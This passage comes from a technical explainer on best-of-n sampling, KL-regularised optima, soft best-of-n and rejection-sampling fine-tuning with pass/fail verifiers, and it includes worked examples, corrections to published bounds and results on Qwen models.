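with H_0 = 0. A pass on the first draw gives an estimate of 0, and a pass on the tenth gives 2.83. Beirami and colleagues prove that the average is exactly log(1/p). A quick way to see this is to note that the term 1/k appears only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1−p)^k. The average is therefore the sum of (1−p)^k/k over all k ≥ 1, and that is the standard series for −log p.

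In *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) trace the estimator to work from the mid-20th century. They use it to test models of human behaviour, drawing simulated responses until one matches the participant's. Its variance is the sum of (1−p)^k/k² over k ≥ 1, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. No unbiased estimator based on the same draws has a lower variance. A single run is still noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.14 nats around a true value of 2.30 in the running example.

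Continuing to sample after the first pass reduces the noise. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, samples until the r-th pass. If that takes N draws, H_(N−1) − H_(r−1) is an unbiased estimate of log(1/p), with a variance below 1/(r−1) for every p. With r = 26, the standard deviation is below 0.2 nats, and at p = 0.1 the method takes 260 draws on average. Averaging the estimates from 26 separate runs to the first pass would also take 260 draws on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.22 nats.

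### Estimating the divergence from measured pass rates

In practice, researchers want the average divergence over a set of prompts but don't know the exact pass rates. They can estimate the average fairly easily with the exact formula, which needs only counts of passes and failures and so works even for a model that doesn't reveal its token probabilities. The basic procedure is to draw m answers to each prompt, count the c that pass, use c/m as the pass rate in the formula, and average the results over prompts.

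Averaging the pass rates across prompts before applying the formula can give the wrong average divergence. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.01 and the other half 0.5, for an average of 0.255. For best-of-16, applying the formula to this average overestimates the divergence, giving 1.31 nats instead of 0.48. For sampling until the first pass, it underestimates the divergence, giving 1.37 nats instead of 2.65.

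Putting c/m into the formula also introduces some bias. When m is at least n, the success rate q has a standard unbiased estimate, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. It is the share of all possible batches of n among the m draws that contain at least one pass. However, van Opheusden and colleagues explain that any estimate of log p from a fixed number of draws is biased. The obvious choice, log(c/m), is minus infinity when nothing passes. Using log((c+1)/(m+1)) instead keeps the estimate finite, but the bias is still about one nat or more if p is below 1/(2m). Averaging over more prompts reduces random error but not this bias.

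The exact formula assigns a divergence of zero to prompts with no observed pass, which is right only if the model can never pass them. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can sometimes pass such prompts when sampled again. On problems from a mathematics benchmark that each of five Qwen2.5 models had failed 100 times out of 100, the models' pass@50 with fresh samples was between 11% and 18%. On 1,000 harder problems that the largest of these models had failed 128 times out of 128, its pass@128 with fresh samples was 19%.

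If all 1,000 problems had the same pass rate, that rate would be about 0.16%, and best-of-128 would have a divergence of 0.73 nats on each problem. If instead a fifth of the problems had a pass rate of 2% and the rest had a pass rate of zero, the average divergence would be 0.67 nats. The original counts would have given a divergence of zero in both cases.

Reporting a range is a simple safeguard. If none of m answers passes, pass rates up to about 3/m are compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level. For best-of-16, the true divergence on such a prompt could be as high as 0.70 nats with m = 100, but only 0.09 with m = 1,000. Drawing many times more answers than n therefore solves most of the problem for best-of-n, since prompts with pass rates far below 1/n contribute little to the divergence.

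When more sampling is impractical, researchers can model the distribution of pass rates across prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues did this to predict how pass@k grows with k. They found that pass rates on mathematics problems often have a heavy tail near zero, meaning that a model solves many of the problems only very rarely. Their method fits a smooth distribution to the observed counts. It groups together all pass rates too small to measure and matches the fitted share of problems in that group to the observed share with no passes. On synthetic data, its estimate of the rate of improvement had about a tenth of the relative error of a standard curve fit. Averaging the exact KL formula over the fitted distribution would give an estimate that includes prompts with no observed pass, but the estimate would depend on the assumed shape of the tail.

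For sampling until the first pass, prompts with very low pass rates matter much more, because log(1/p) keeps rising as p falls. One run to the first pass on each of 1,000 prompts would estimate their average divergence with a standard error of about 0.04 nats, but this may take too many draws to be practical. If the density of pass rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1) with b between 0 and 1, the average of log(1/p) is finite but the average number of draws is infinite, so a cap on draws is unavoidable. If we record H_c for a prompt that has not passed after c draws, the estimate is too low on average. With a cap of 100 draws, the shortfall is negligible at p = 0.1 but about 1.8 nats at p = 0.001.

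## Is best-of-n the KL-regularised optimum?

On a single prompt with a pass/fail verifier, best-of-n is exactly the KL-regularised optimum. No other policy reaches the same pass rate with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Across a set of prompts it is not optimal, because a fixed n changes the model's output too much on easy prompts and too little on hard ones. With graded rewards, best-of-n is often close to optimal, but there are simple exceptions.

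### One prompt: every n matches one β

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the probability of every passing answer by one constant and that of every failing answer by another, and the ratio of the first constant to the second is exp(1/β). Best-of-n also uses two constants, q/p for passes and (1−p)^(n−1) for failures, where q = 1 − (1−p)^n.

Since probabilities must add up to one, the ratio of the two constants determines the whole distribution. The two methods therefore give the same distribution when their ratios are equal:

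exp(1/β) = [ 1 − (1−p)^n ] / [ p·(1−p)^(n−1) ]

The right-hand side is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the odds of passing. In the running example, where p = 0.1, best-of-16 raises the odds from 1/9 to about 4.4, a factor of 39.6, so the matching β is 0.27. For n = 4 the matching β is 0.64, and for n = 64 it is 0.11.

Whole numbers n give only some values of β, but a user can reach the values in between by choosing n at random. To pass exactly half the time in the running example, the user draws six answers on a random 41% of queries and seven on the other 59%. This mixture still multiplies the probability of every passing answer by one constant and that of every failing answer by another, so it is the optimum for β = 0.455.

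The match depends on breaking ties at random, so a rule that returns the shortest pass is not optimal for this objective.

### Why no policy does better on that prompt

Dymetman gives three formulas that connect β, the optimum's pass rate μ and its KL divergence from the reference model, κ:

- μ = p·exp(1/β) / [ (1−p) + p·exp(1/β) ]
- 1/β = log( μ/(1−μ) ) − log( p/(1−p) )
- κ(μ) = μ·log(μ/p) + (1−μ)·log( (1−μ)/(1−p) )

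Setting μ = q in the last formula gives the exact KL divergence of best-of-n.

The proof that κ(μ) is the lowest possible cost uses the identity J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β). Take any policy π with pass rate μ, and choose β so that the optimum π_β has the same pass rate. Write the identity once for π and once for π_β, then subtract. The pass rates cancel, leaving

KL(π‖π_ref) = κ(μ) + KL(π‖π_β)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if π and π_β are the same distribution. A policy with a higher pass rate cannot have a smaller KL divergence from the starting model either, because κ increases with μ above the starting pass rate.

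The last term also measures the excess divergence of a policy that is not optimal. Suppose a trained model passes 81% of the time in the running example, as best-of-16 does, but produces only half of the passing answers, measured by their probability under the starting model. Each answer in that half is then twice as likely as under best-of-16, so the model's divergence is higher by 0.81·log 2, at 1.98 nats instead of 1.42.

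On a plot of pass rate against exact KL divergence for one prompt, a reinforcement-learning run can therefore reach the best-of-n curve but never rise above it. If a plot appears to show otherwise, it probably uses log n − (n−1)/n instead of the exact KL divergence for best-of-n, or averages over several prompts.

Dymetman recommends choosing a target pass rate instead of β, because the same β gives different pass rates for different models. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the starting pass rate p is 0.1, β = 0.46 if it is 0.5, and an infinite β if it is already 0.9. Best-of-n reaches a target pass rate μ with log(1−μ)/log(1−p) draws. For the same 90% target, that is about 22 draws at p = 0.1, between three and four at p = 0.5, and one at p = 0.9.

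### Many prompts: a fixed n is not optimal

Developers usually want a high average pass rate with a small average divergence over many prompts. The objective is then an average of one term per prompt, with the same β in every term. If the policy can take any form, the best policy is the KL-regularised optimum for that β on every prompt.

Best-of-n uses the same n throughout, which is different. The factor that multiplies the odds of passing can also be written as a sum:

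exp(1/β) = 1 + 1/(1−p) + 1/(1−p)² + … + 1/(1−p)^(n−1)

The sum has n terms, each at least 1, and all but the first grow with p. On very hard prompts the factor is close to n, so the matching β is close to its largest possible value, 1/log n. On easy prompts the factor is very large.

| Pass rate p | Pass rate with best-of-16 | Factor on the odds | Matching β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | about 10¹⁵ | 0.03 |
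| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 65,535 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 39.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 17.3 | 0.35 |

A smaller β means a stronger push towards passing, so best-of-n pushes hardest on prompts where the model already succeeds. The slope of κ(μ) is 1/β, so a small amount of extra divergence raises the pass rate by β per nat. With best-of-16, this gain is 0.35 per nat on a prompt with p = 0.01 but only 0.09 on a prompt with p = 0.5. Moving some of the divergence from the easy prompt to the hard one would therefore raise the average pass rate.

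Take a set with equal numbers of these two kinds of prompt:

| Method | Pass rate, p = 0.5 | Pass rate, p = 0.01 | Average pass rate | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.000 | 0.149 | 0.574 | 0.483 |
| Optimum, β = 0.318 | 0.959 | 0.190 | 0.574 | 0.459 |

The optimum's pass rate is four percentage points lower on the easy prompts and four higher on the hard ones, and its divergence is 5% lower. Alternatively, a single β of about 0.31 would use the full 0.483 nats and raise the average pass rate to 0.582.

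This loss is modest. In the same example, the excess is also about 5% at n = 4 and only 0.5% at n = 64. It stays small partly because best-of-n's divergence on a prompt cannot exceed log(1/p), which is low for easy prompts.

A user who roughly knows the pass rates can remove the loss by varying n across prompts. To match β = 0.318, the easy prompts need four or five draws and the hard ones about 21, which averages 13 per prompt instead of 16. If the user stops at the first pass, however, the optimal allocation takes more draws on average, 10.5 instead of 8.4. With early stopping, best-of-16 already makes only two draws on a typical easy prompt, so reducing n saves little there.

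The gap between easy and hard prompts in the number of draws needed widens as optimisation gets stronger. Matching the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.1 takes about 14 draws when the pass rate p is 0.5, 74 when it is 0.1 and 538 when it is 0.01.

Whether the fixed n is a flaw depends on how the developer weights the prompts. Best-of-16 would be optimal in the two-prompt example if a gain in pass rate on the easy prompts were worth 3.9 times as much as the same gain on the hard ones. Few developers would choose those weights, and some would give more weight to the hard prompts.

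### An objective that favours hard prompts

If users will sample k answers and need only one to pass, the natural objective is pass@k instead of the ordinary pass rate. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out the optimum for this objective with a KL penalty. For one prompt it is

pass@k(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Because pass@k depends only on the policy's pass rate μ, the cheapest way to reach any given value is still to multiply passes by one constant and failures by another. The only remaining choice is μ, which maximises 1 − (1−μ)^k − β·κ(μ). Setting the derivative to zero gives their equation for μ:

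k·(1−μ)^(k−1) = β · log( μ(1−p) / (p(1−μ)) )

The left side falls as μ rises and the right side grows, so there is exactly one solution. It is also the optimum of the ordinary objective with a different penalty,

β_eff = β / [ k·(1−μ)^(k−1) ]

On an easy prompt, (1−μ)^(k−1) is tiny and β_eff is huge, so the optimum barely changes the model. For example, a model that passes half the time will almost certainly pass at least once in 16 attempts, so there is almost nothing left to gain. On a hard prompt, β_eff is much smaller.

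| Starting pass rate | Best-of-16 | Ordinary optimum, β = 0.3 | Pass@16 optimum, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 97% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 14% |

Each column shows the pass rate of a single returned answer. At p = 0.01, the pass@16 optimum is slightly below the ordinary optimum. With k = 16, the pass@k objective raises the pass rate more than the ordinary objective does only if the resulting pass rate is below about 17%. On the hardest prompts, the difference is large and in the opposite direction to best-of-n.

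The success rate of best-of-16 is the reference model's pass@16, but best-of-16 is not the optimum for the pass@16 objective. That objective is meant for a model that will itself be sampled 16 times.

Matrenok and colleagues use the result to adapt existing training methods. They estimate each prompt's starting pass rate once, from samples of the reference model, and solve the equation for μ. They then adjust β for that prompt or, equivalently, multiply its reward by k·(1−μ)^(k−1). Methods that train on one answer at a time can then target the pass@k optimum, without needing a group of k answers for every update.

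### Graded rewards: close to optimal, with exceptions

When rewards never tie and no single answer is probable, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n·u^(n−1). The optimum multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the reward. The two agree at every quantile only if

r = b + (n−1)·β·log u

for some maximum reward b. The shortfall from b then follows an exponential distribution with mean (n−1)·β. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, without ties, this is the only family of rewards for which best-of-n and the optimum are identical. They conclude that an exact match requires continuous rewards. A pass/fail verifier escapes that conclusion because it breaks their assumption of no ties.

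A near match is much easier to get. They show that for d equally probable answers with rewards of this form, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum is about n/(8(n−2)d²). With 100 answers and n = 16, that is about 0.00001 nats.

Best-of-n is also close to optimal when the reward is the answer's quantile, which makes the average reward the win rate against the reference model. With n = 3, it wins 75% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.432 nats, while the optimum needs 0.409 nats for the same win rate. At n = 16 the difference is 0.002 nats. According to Beirami and colleagues, later work by Gui and colleagues (2024) showed that this gap is small when every answer is improbable. Choosing n at random can reduce the gap further. Best-of-Poisson, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), does this and stays within 0.007 nats of the optimum when rewards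 are uniformly distributed.

Similar performance does not require similar distributions. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with their three-answer model, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Its answers have win rates of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95 under their definition, although the paper prints 0.3 and 0.75 for the first two. With the corrected values, best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.717, and the optimum with that win rate compares as follows:

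| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 0.445 |
| Optimum | 0.045 | 0.564 | 0.391 | 0.413 |

Best-of-4 almost never returns the worst answer, while the optimum returns both the worst and the best answers more often. Their divergences still differ by only 8%.

The gap can be much wider when the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, plot an example with three answers that have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.239 with a KL divergence of 0.42 nats. The optimum reaches the same average with 0.21 nats, half as much. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so much of its divergence comes from replacing the worst answer with the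 middle one, which is hardly better. In their plot, best-of-n approaches the optimal curve only when n is about 50.

According to Balasundaram and Rameshwar, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied long answers made of m independent tokens, with a reward that is a sum over tokens. In this setting, if n grows as exp(mδ), where δ is the KL allowed per token, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this result to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

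These theorems have limited relevance to typical uses of best-of-n. With 100 tokens and 0.1 nats per token, n would have to be about 22,000. The theorems also allow the total divergence between the two methods to keep growing with length, as long as it grows more slowly than m. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not give a reward that is a sum over tokens.

### Soft best-of-n

Verdun and colleagues propose a variant that aims directly at the optimum for a chosen β:

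1. Draw n answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of exp(r/β).
3. Return one of the n at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

As β shrinks towards zero with n fixed, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, the choice becomes uniform, so the method simply samples from the reference model. If β stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution approaches the optimum π_β.

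With a pass/fail verifier and K passes among the n draws, soft best-of-n returns a pass with probability

K·w / (K·w + n − K), where w = exp(1/β)

It treats all passes alike and all failures alike, so on any single prompt it lies on the same optimal curve as best-of-n. Softening therefore cannot improve the trade-off on one prompt, but it can improve the trade-off across prompts because the user sets β directly.

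In the two-prompt example with β = 0.318, soft best-of-16 passes 95% of the time on the easy prompts and 9% on the hard ones, while the optimum for that β passes 96% and 19% of the time. Soft best-of-16 falls short of the optimum on the hard prompts because 16 draws are too few, and most batches contain no pass to give weight to. Even so, its average divergence is only 1.3% above the minimum for its average pass rate, compared with 5% for best-of-16.

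Soft best-of-n never has a larger KL divergence from the reference model than the optimum it approximates. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves this for any reward whose optimum has a finite divergence. For a pass/fail reward, this happens because the probability of returning a pass is a concave function of K/n, the fraction of samples that pass, so random variation in K lowers the average probability.

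This can improve greatly on an earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues, which ignores the pass rate and depends only on n, β and the range of the rewards. In the running example with n = 16 and β = 0.455, that earlier bound is 1.79 nats, although the true divergence cannot exceed the optimum's 0.51.

Phan and colleagues also give an estimate of the divergence for graded rewards, where the pass/fail formula does not apply. If draw i is selected with probability a_i, the estimate is the sum of a_i·log(n·a_i) over the batch. Its average is at least the divergence of soft best-of-n and exceeds the optimum's divergence by less than log 2. In their simulations, the average over 64 batches was very close to the true average.

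The remaining question is how fast soft best-of-n approaches the optimum. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that

KL(π_β‖soft best-of-n) ≤ (1/n)·sinh²( 1/(2β) )

so the divergence falls at least as fast as 1/n. They also argue that this rate cannot be improved, using a pass/fail example, but the calculation contains an error. It drops a term of order 1/n, and as a result the approximate probabilities of passing and failing no longer add up to one. With p = 0.5, β = 1 and n = 10, they add up to 0.98, and the formula gives a divergence of 0.021 nats. The exact value is 0.0009.

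For a pass/fail reward the divergence in fact falls as 1/n², because the error in the pass rate is of order 1/n and, for small errors, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the error. Their separate lower bound, under which the total variation distance shrinks no faster than 1/√n, cannot be right either. Soft best-of-n is a form of self-normalised importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) shows that the bias of these estimates is of order 1/n for bounded functions, so the total variation distance shrinks at least that fast.

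The faster rate makes soft best-of-n more practical than the published bound suggests. Under a condition that Verdun and colleagues derive from their bound, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 nats from the optimum at β = 0.318 takes 555 draws. In the two-prompt example, 50 draws are enough for both kinds of prompt.

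## What does fine-tuning on passing answers aim at?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model to imitate the filtered model. Best-of-n approaches the filtered model as n grows, and the KL-regularised optimum approaches it as β falls to zero. RFT's target is therefore further from the reference model than the target of reinforcement learning with any positive β. The trained network may differ from RFT's target because it learns from a limited number of answers and may be unable to represent that target.

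### Maximum likelihood as a forward KL

Write π₊ for the filtered model. It gives each passing answer the probability π_ref(y)/p and each failing answer zero. If developers sample from the reference model and train on every pass, they minimise

L(θ) = −E_x Σ π_ref(y|x) · v(y) · log π_θ(y|x)

where π_θ is the network in training, E_x is the average over training prompts and the sum runs over answers. Since π_ref·v equals p·π₊, the loss can be rewritten as

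L(θ) = E_x [ p(x) · KL(π₊‖π_θ) ] + a term that does not depend on θ

So RFT minimises the forward KL to the filtered model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* for a single prompt, where the factor p makes no difference. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same result.

When training covers many prompts, the factor p gives easy prompts more weight. With 100 draws each, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 supplies about 50 training answers, and one with a pass rate of 0.01 supplies about one. This wouldn't matter if the network could match π₊ on every prompt, but a real network has to compromise between prompts, and the weighting favours a closer match on the easy ones.

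Developers can even out the weights by keeping at most a few passes per prompt. With a cap of four, prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.1 both supply about four answers, though the prompt at 0.01 still supplies only one. If they randomly choose which passes to keep, the target on each prompt is still π₊.

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give a more general identity. If the training answers come from any sampler s, and each has a weight w in the loss, then the target is proportional to s·w, and each prompt counts in proportion to its average weight. The identity shows how some common choices change the target:

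- Removing duplicates favours rare solutions. Suppose a prompt has two correct solutions, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. The filtered model gives the rarer one 10% of the time. If developers draw 100 answers and keep one copy of each solution, the rarer one makes up about 39% of the training data. The target's divergence from the reference model rises from 2.30 to 2.59 nats.
- Dividing each answer's loss by its length favours short answers, because it is the same as giving each answer a weight of 1/length.
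- Showing the model a hint while it samples, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR, replaces the reference model with the hinted model. The target is then the hinted model conditioned on passing, and its divergence from the reference model can exceed log(1/p).

### The closest model that always passes

Dymetman's proof that π₊ is the closest such model to the reference model takes only a few lines. Take any model q that always passes. Every answer it can give has π_ref(y) = p·π₊(y), so

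KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π₊) + log(1/p)

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals π₊. In the running example, where p = 0.1, a model that always passes therefore has a divergence of at least 2.30 nats. If it always gave the same solution, which the reference model gives once in 1,000 answers, the divergence would be 6.91 nats.

Passing answers have the same relative probabilities under the KL-regularised optimum π_β as under π₊, so if π_β passes with probability μ, then every passing answer is 1/μ times as probable under π₊ as under π_β. The forward KL is therefore

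KL(π₊‖π_β) = log(1/μ) = log( 1 + exp(−1/β)·(1−p)/p )

which goes to zero as β does. In the running example it is 0.69 nats at β = 0.455 and 0.01 at β = 0.147. Kruszewski and colleagues had already proved convergence in total variation, where the distance is 1 − μ, and Dymetman added the result for forward KL.

### Why only one direction of KL is usable

The KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_β‖π₊), is infinite for every positive β, because π_β sometimes fails and π₊ never does. The same is true of any network that can fail. This includes standard language models, which give every possible token, and therefore every failing answer, a positive probability.

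As Dymetman points out, this makes the reverse KL to the filtered model useless as a training objective, because it is infinite both for a model that fails once in a million queries and for one that fails half the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty avoids the problem by aiming at π_β, which gives failing answers a small but positive probability.

The forward KL stays finite, and it splits into two parts:

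KL(π₊‖π_θ) = log(1/μ_θ) + KL(π₊‖π_θ conditioned on passing)

Here μ_θ is the network's pass rate. The first part measures how often the network fails, and the second measures how much its mix of passing answers differs from the filtered model's. Neither part can be negative, so a small forward KL guarantees a high pass rate. For example, if the forward KL on a prompt is at most 0.1 nats, the network passes at least 90% of the time on that prompt.

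An example from Dymetman shows how differently the two directions of KL can rank models. Three of the five possible answers pass. One model passes 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among the passes. A second passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer to 88% of queries. The first model is much closer to π₊ in forward KL, at 0.07 nats against 0.91. The regularised objective is higher for the second model once β falls below about 0.064, because the gain of five percentage points in pass rate then outweighs the penalty for the extra divergence.

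### How far RFT overshoots

For any positive β, the KL-regularised optimum still fails occasionally, because raising the pass rate further would cost more in divergence than it gains in reward. RFT has no such stopping point. Shu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that each have probability one half, only one of which passes. The optimum gives the passing answer with probability

π_β(1) = exp(1/β) / ( 1 + exp(1/β) )

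which is 73% at β = 1, while the target of RFT gives it every time. On the regularised objective, the target of RFT scores below the optimum by

β · log( 1/π_β(1) )

At β = 1 the gap is 0.31, half of the optimum's score of 0.62. More data and longer training can't close it, because they only bring the network closer to the wrong target.

The same formula holds for any pass/fail prompt, with the optimum's pass rate μ in place of π_β(1). The filtered model does worse than the starting model whenever β is above (1−p)/log(1/p), which is 0.39 in the running example.

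With the weaker penalties that developers often use, the gap nearly disappears. Even at β = 0.1, which Kruszewski and colleagues describe as a strong penalty, the optimum in the running example passes 99.96% of the time, and the filtered model's score is only 0.00004 lower than the optimum's. The overshoot matters only on prompts with a pass rate near exp(−1/β) or below, about one in 22,000 here. On most prompts, RFT and reinforcement learning have almost the same target. If the trained models differ, the cause is more likely how each method fits that target.

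### A correction that keeps the failures

Shu and colleagues propose a version of RFT that aims at π_β instead. Developers keep every answer, including the failures, and multiply its loss by

exp(v/β) / Z, where Z = (1 − p) + p·exp(1/β)

In the running example at β = 0.455, Z is 1.8, so a passing answer has a weight of 5 and a failing one has a weight of 0.56. If one of ten answers passes, its weight equals the total weight of the nine failures, which matches the optimum's pass rate of one half. Dividing by Z gives every prompt the same total weight and leaves the relative weights within a prompt unchanged.

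These weights are correct only if the training answers come from the reference model. If they come from another sampler s, each weight needs an extra factor of π_ref/s. Capping large weights to make training more stable also changes the target. In the running example, passes make up 10% of the samples, so a cap of 3 limits them to 30% of the total weight.

Developers can also reach π_β without weights by keeping all the passes, keeping each failure with probability exp(−1/β), and training on what remains. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes this as a folklore result. In the running example, the probability of keeping a failure is one in nine, so 100 draws leave about ten passes and ten failures.

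In practice, developers don't know Z, so Shu and colleagues estimate it as the average of exp(v/β) over the N answers drawn for the prompt. The estimate is higher in batches with more passes, which reduces the weight of each pass in those batches. As a result, the target averaged over batches is soft best-of-N instead of π_β.

The difference is large for small N. With N = 8 and β = 0.455, soft best-of-8 passes 36% of the time in the running example, while the optimum passes 50%. As β approaches zero, the target becomes ordinary best-of-8, which passes 57% of the time, rather than the filtered model. Leaving out the division by Z would remove this bias, but easy prompts would again get more weight.

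### The results on Qwen3-8B

Shu and colleagues tested their correction on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems). One run weighted each answer by its raw reward, which means training only on the passing answers, and another used the corrected weights. In both runs, the starting model generated the answers, eight per question on GSM8K.

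| Training method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K training hours | MATH accuracy (%) | MATH training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.72 | – | 55.80 | – |
| Supplied solutions | 88.40 | 2.85 | 57.26 | 5.93 |
| Raw-reward weights | 89.23 | 6.96 | 58.36 | 14.31 |
| Corrected weights | 90.67 | 6.79 | 61.96 | 13.79 |
| GRPO | 90.01 | 45.35 | 61.37 | 55.68 |

The corrected weights gave the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, but each figure comes from a single run. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the corrected weights lead GRPO there by about nine questions and raw-reward weights by 19. Either lead could be due to chance. The 3.6-point gain over raw-reward weights on MATH is more convincing.

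The cause of the gain is less clear. Shu and colleagues attribute it to aiming at the right target, π_β. But the filtered model passes more often than π_β on every prompt, so aiming at π_β should not raise accuracy by itself.

The weighting of prompts is a more likely explanation. With raw-reward weights, a question that the model solves once in eight attempts counts an eighth as much as one it solves every time, whereas the corrected weights count both equally, which shifts emphasis to hard questions. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their runs do not vary this normalisation separately from the exponential weights. Training on passes alone, with the same total weight for every question, would separate the two effects.

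The corrected weights cut training time by 85% on GSM8K and 75% on MATH compared with GRPO. Shu and colleagues call this a saving in optimisation time, so the figures may leave out the time spent generating and checking the answers beforehand. With only eight answers per question, though, the saving would probably still be substantial if the figures included that time.

### Prompts without a passing answer

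If a prompt's pass rate p is 0.01, the chance of no pass in N draws, (1−p)^N, is 92% for eight draws and 37% for 100. A 95% chance of at least one pass requires about 3/p draws, or 300 for this prompt.

RFT skips a prompt if all N answers fail. With the corrected weights, however, the estimate of Z for such a prompt is exactly 1 and every failure has a weight of 1, so the network trains on wrong answers to the questions it couldn't solve. In theory this does little harm, because the answers come from the reference model and training on them only holds the network near its starting point. But over many epochs, the network could start to memorise these wrong answers.

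Extra epochs cannot supply a missing answer. Shu and colleagues prove that a policy restricted to a stored set of answers S scores below the optimum by at least

β · log( 1/π_β(S) )

where π_β(S) is the probability that the optimum gives an answer in S. If S contains no pass, such a policy never passes, no matter how many attempts it gets. A real network is not restricted in this way, because it uses the same weights for all prompts and may learn from one problem how to solve another. The theorem limits what the stored answers to a prompt can teach about that prompt, and the network may still learn to pass it.

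Even when a batch contains passes, there may be too few to learn from. Shu and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give roughly the same precision. For 100 draws in the running example, it is 36 when the target is the optimum for β = 0.455 and ten when the target is the filtered model. For 100 draws on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01, it is four when the target is a pass rate of one half. Lowering β puts more weight on the rare passes but does not add more passes to the batch.

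The training curves from Shu and colleagues are consistent with these limits. With one fixed set of answers and the corrected weights, Qwen3-0.6B improved on GSM8K from 48.3% to 54.4% in 5,000 steps, then fell to 51.8% by step 9,000. The larger Qwen3.5-9B rose from 92.0% to 95.1% in 16,000 steps, then fell back to 92.0% by step 24,000. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that RFT can overfit to its finite pool of samples in this way.

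One remedy is to draw new answers from the improved model, as expert iteration does. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) instead has the model revise its attempts using an expert's answer. Collecting a pass takes 1/S draws on average instead of 1/p, where S is the probability that a revision passes. Revised answers do not follow the reference model's distribution, so fine-tuning on them also changes the target.

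### The KL bound does not carry over to the trained network

When developers keep every passing answer, the training answers are exact samples from π₊, whose KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/p). The divergence of the network trained on these samples starts at zero and can end up below log(1/p) or far above it.

Memorisation can push it far above. Suppose a prompt in the running example has ten different passing answers in the training set. Each is 100 tokens long, and the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.8. A network that fits these data perfectly gives each answer 10% of the time, and its divergence is

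log( 0.1 / 0.8^100 ) ≈ 20.0 nats

The filtered model's divergence is 2.30. This network also exceeds the limit on individual answers. Best-of-n makes an answer at most 1/p times as likely, which is ten times here, but this network makes each of the ten answers about 500 million times as likely.

A good fit to the filtered model does not guarantee a small divergence from the reference model either. For example, a network might sample from π₊ 99% of the time and otherwise write a garbled text whose probability under the reference model is e^(−1000). Its forward KL from π₊ is only 0.01 nats, but its divergence from the reference model is 12.2 nats. Maximum likelihood barely penalises the garbled text, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the training data. Shu and colleagues use a similar example to show that the forward KL can be small while the reverse KL is arbitrarily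 large.

The filtered model can also be hard for a network to represent. To write an answer one token at a time, a network that imitates π₊ needs these probabilities:

π₊(token | text so far) = π_ref(token | text so far) · P(pass | text so far + token) / P(pass | text so far)

To reproduce the filtered model, a model must account for how each token affects the reference model's chance of eventually passing. Suppose the reference model starts with each of two approaches half the time, and passes 15% of the time with the first and 5% with the second. The filtered model then starts with the first approach 75% of the time. Dymetman notes that for some models and fairly simple verifiers, no autoregressive network can reproduce the filtered model.

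Dymetman's toy experiment shows how low this can keep the pass rate. The answers are three symbols long, and the verifier passes those whose first and last symbols match. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. The reference model passes about 35% of the time, and the best forward-KL fit to the filtered model passes only about 39%. Its forward KL is 1.02 nats, of which about 0.94 comes from the probability it puts on failing answers. The same restricted model could pass almost every time by almost always writing one symbol three times, but it would then almost never give the other correct answers.

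Kruszewski and colleagues also found a shortfall in a realistic setting, training a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One of their methods, like RFT, minimises the forward KL to the filtered model, but it draws fresh samples from the current model throughout training. It raised the pass rate on held-out problems from 55.3% to 61.8%, although the filtered model always passes. A variant of GRPO with no KL penalty reached 70.0%.

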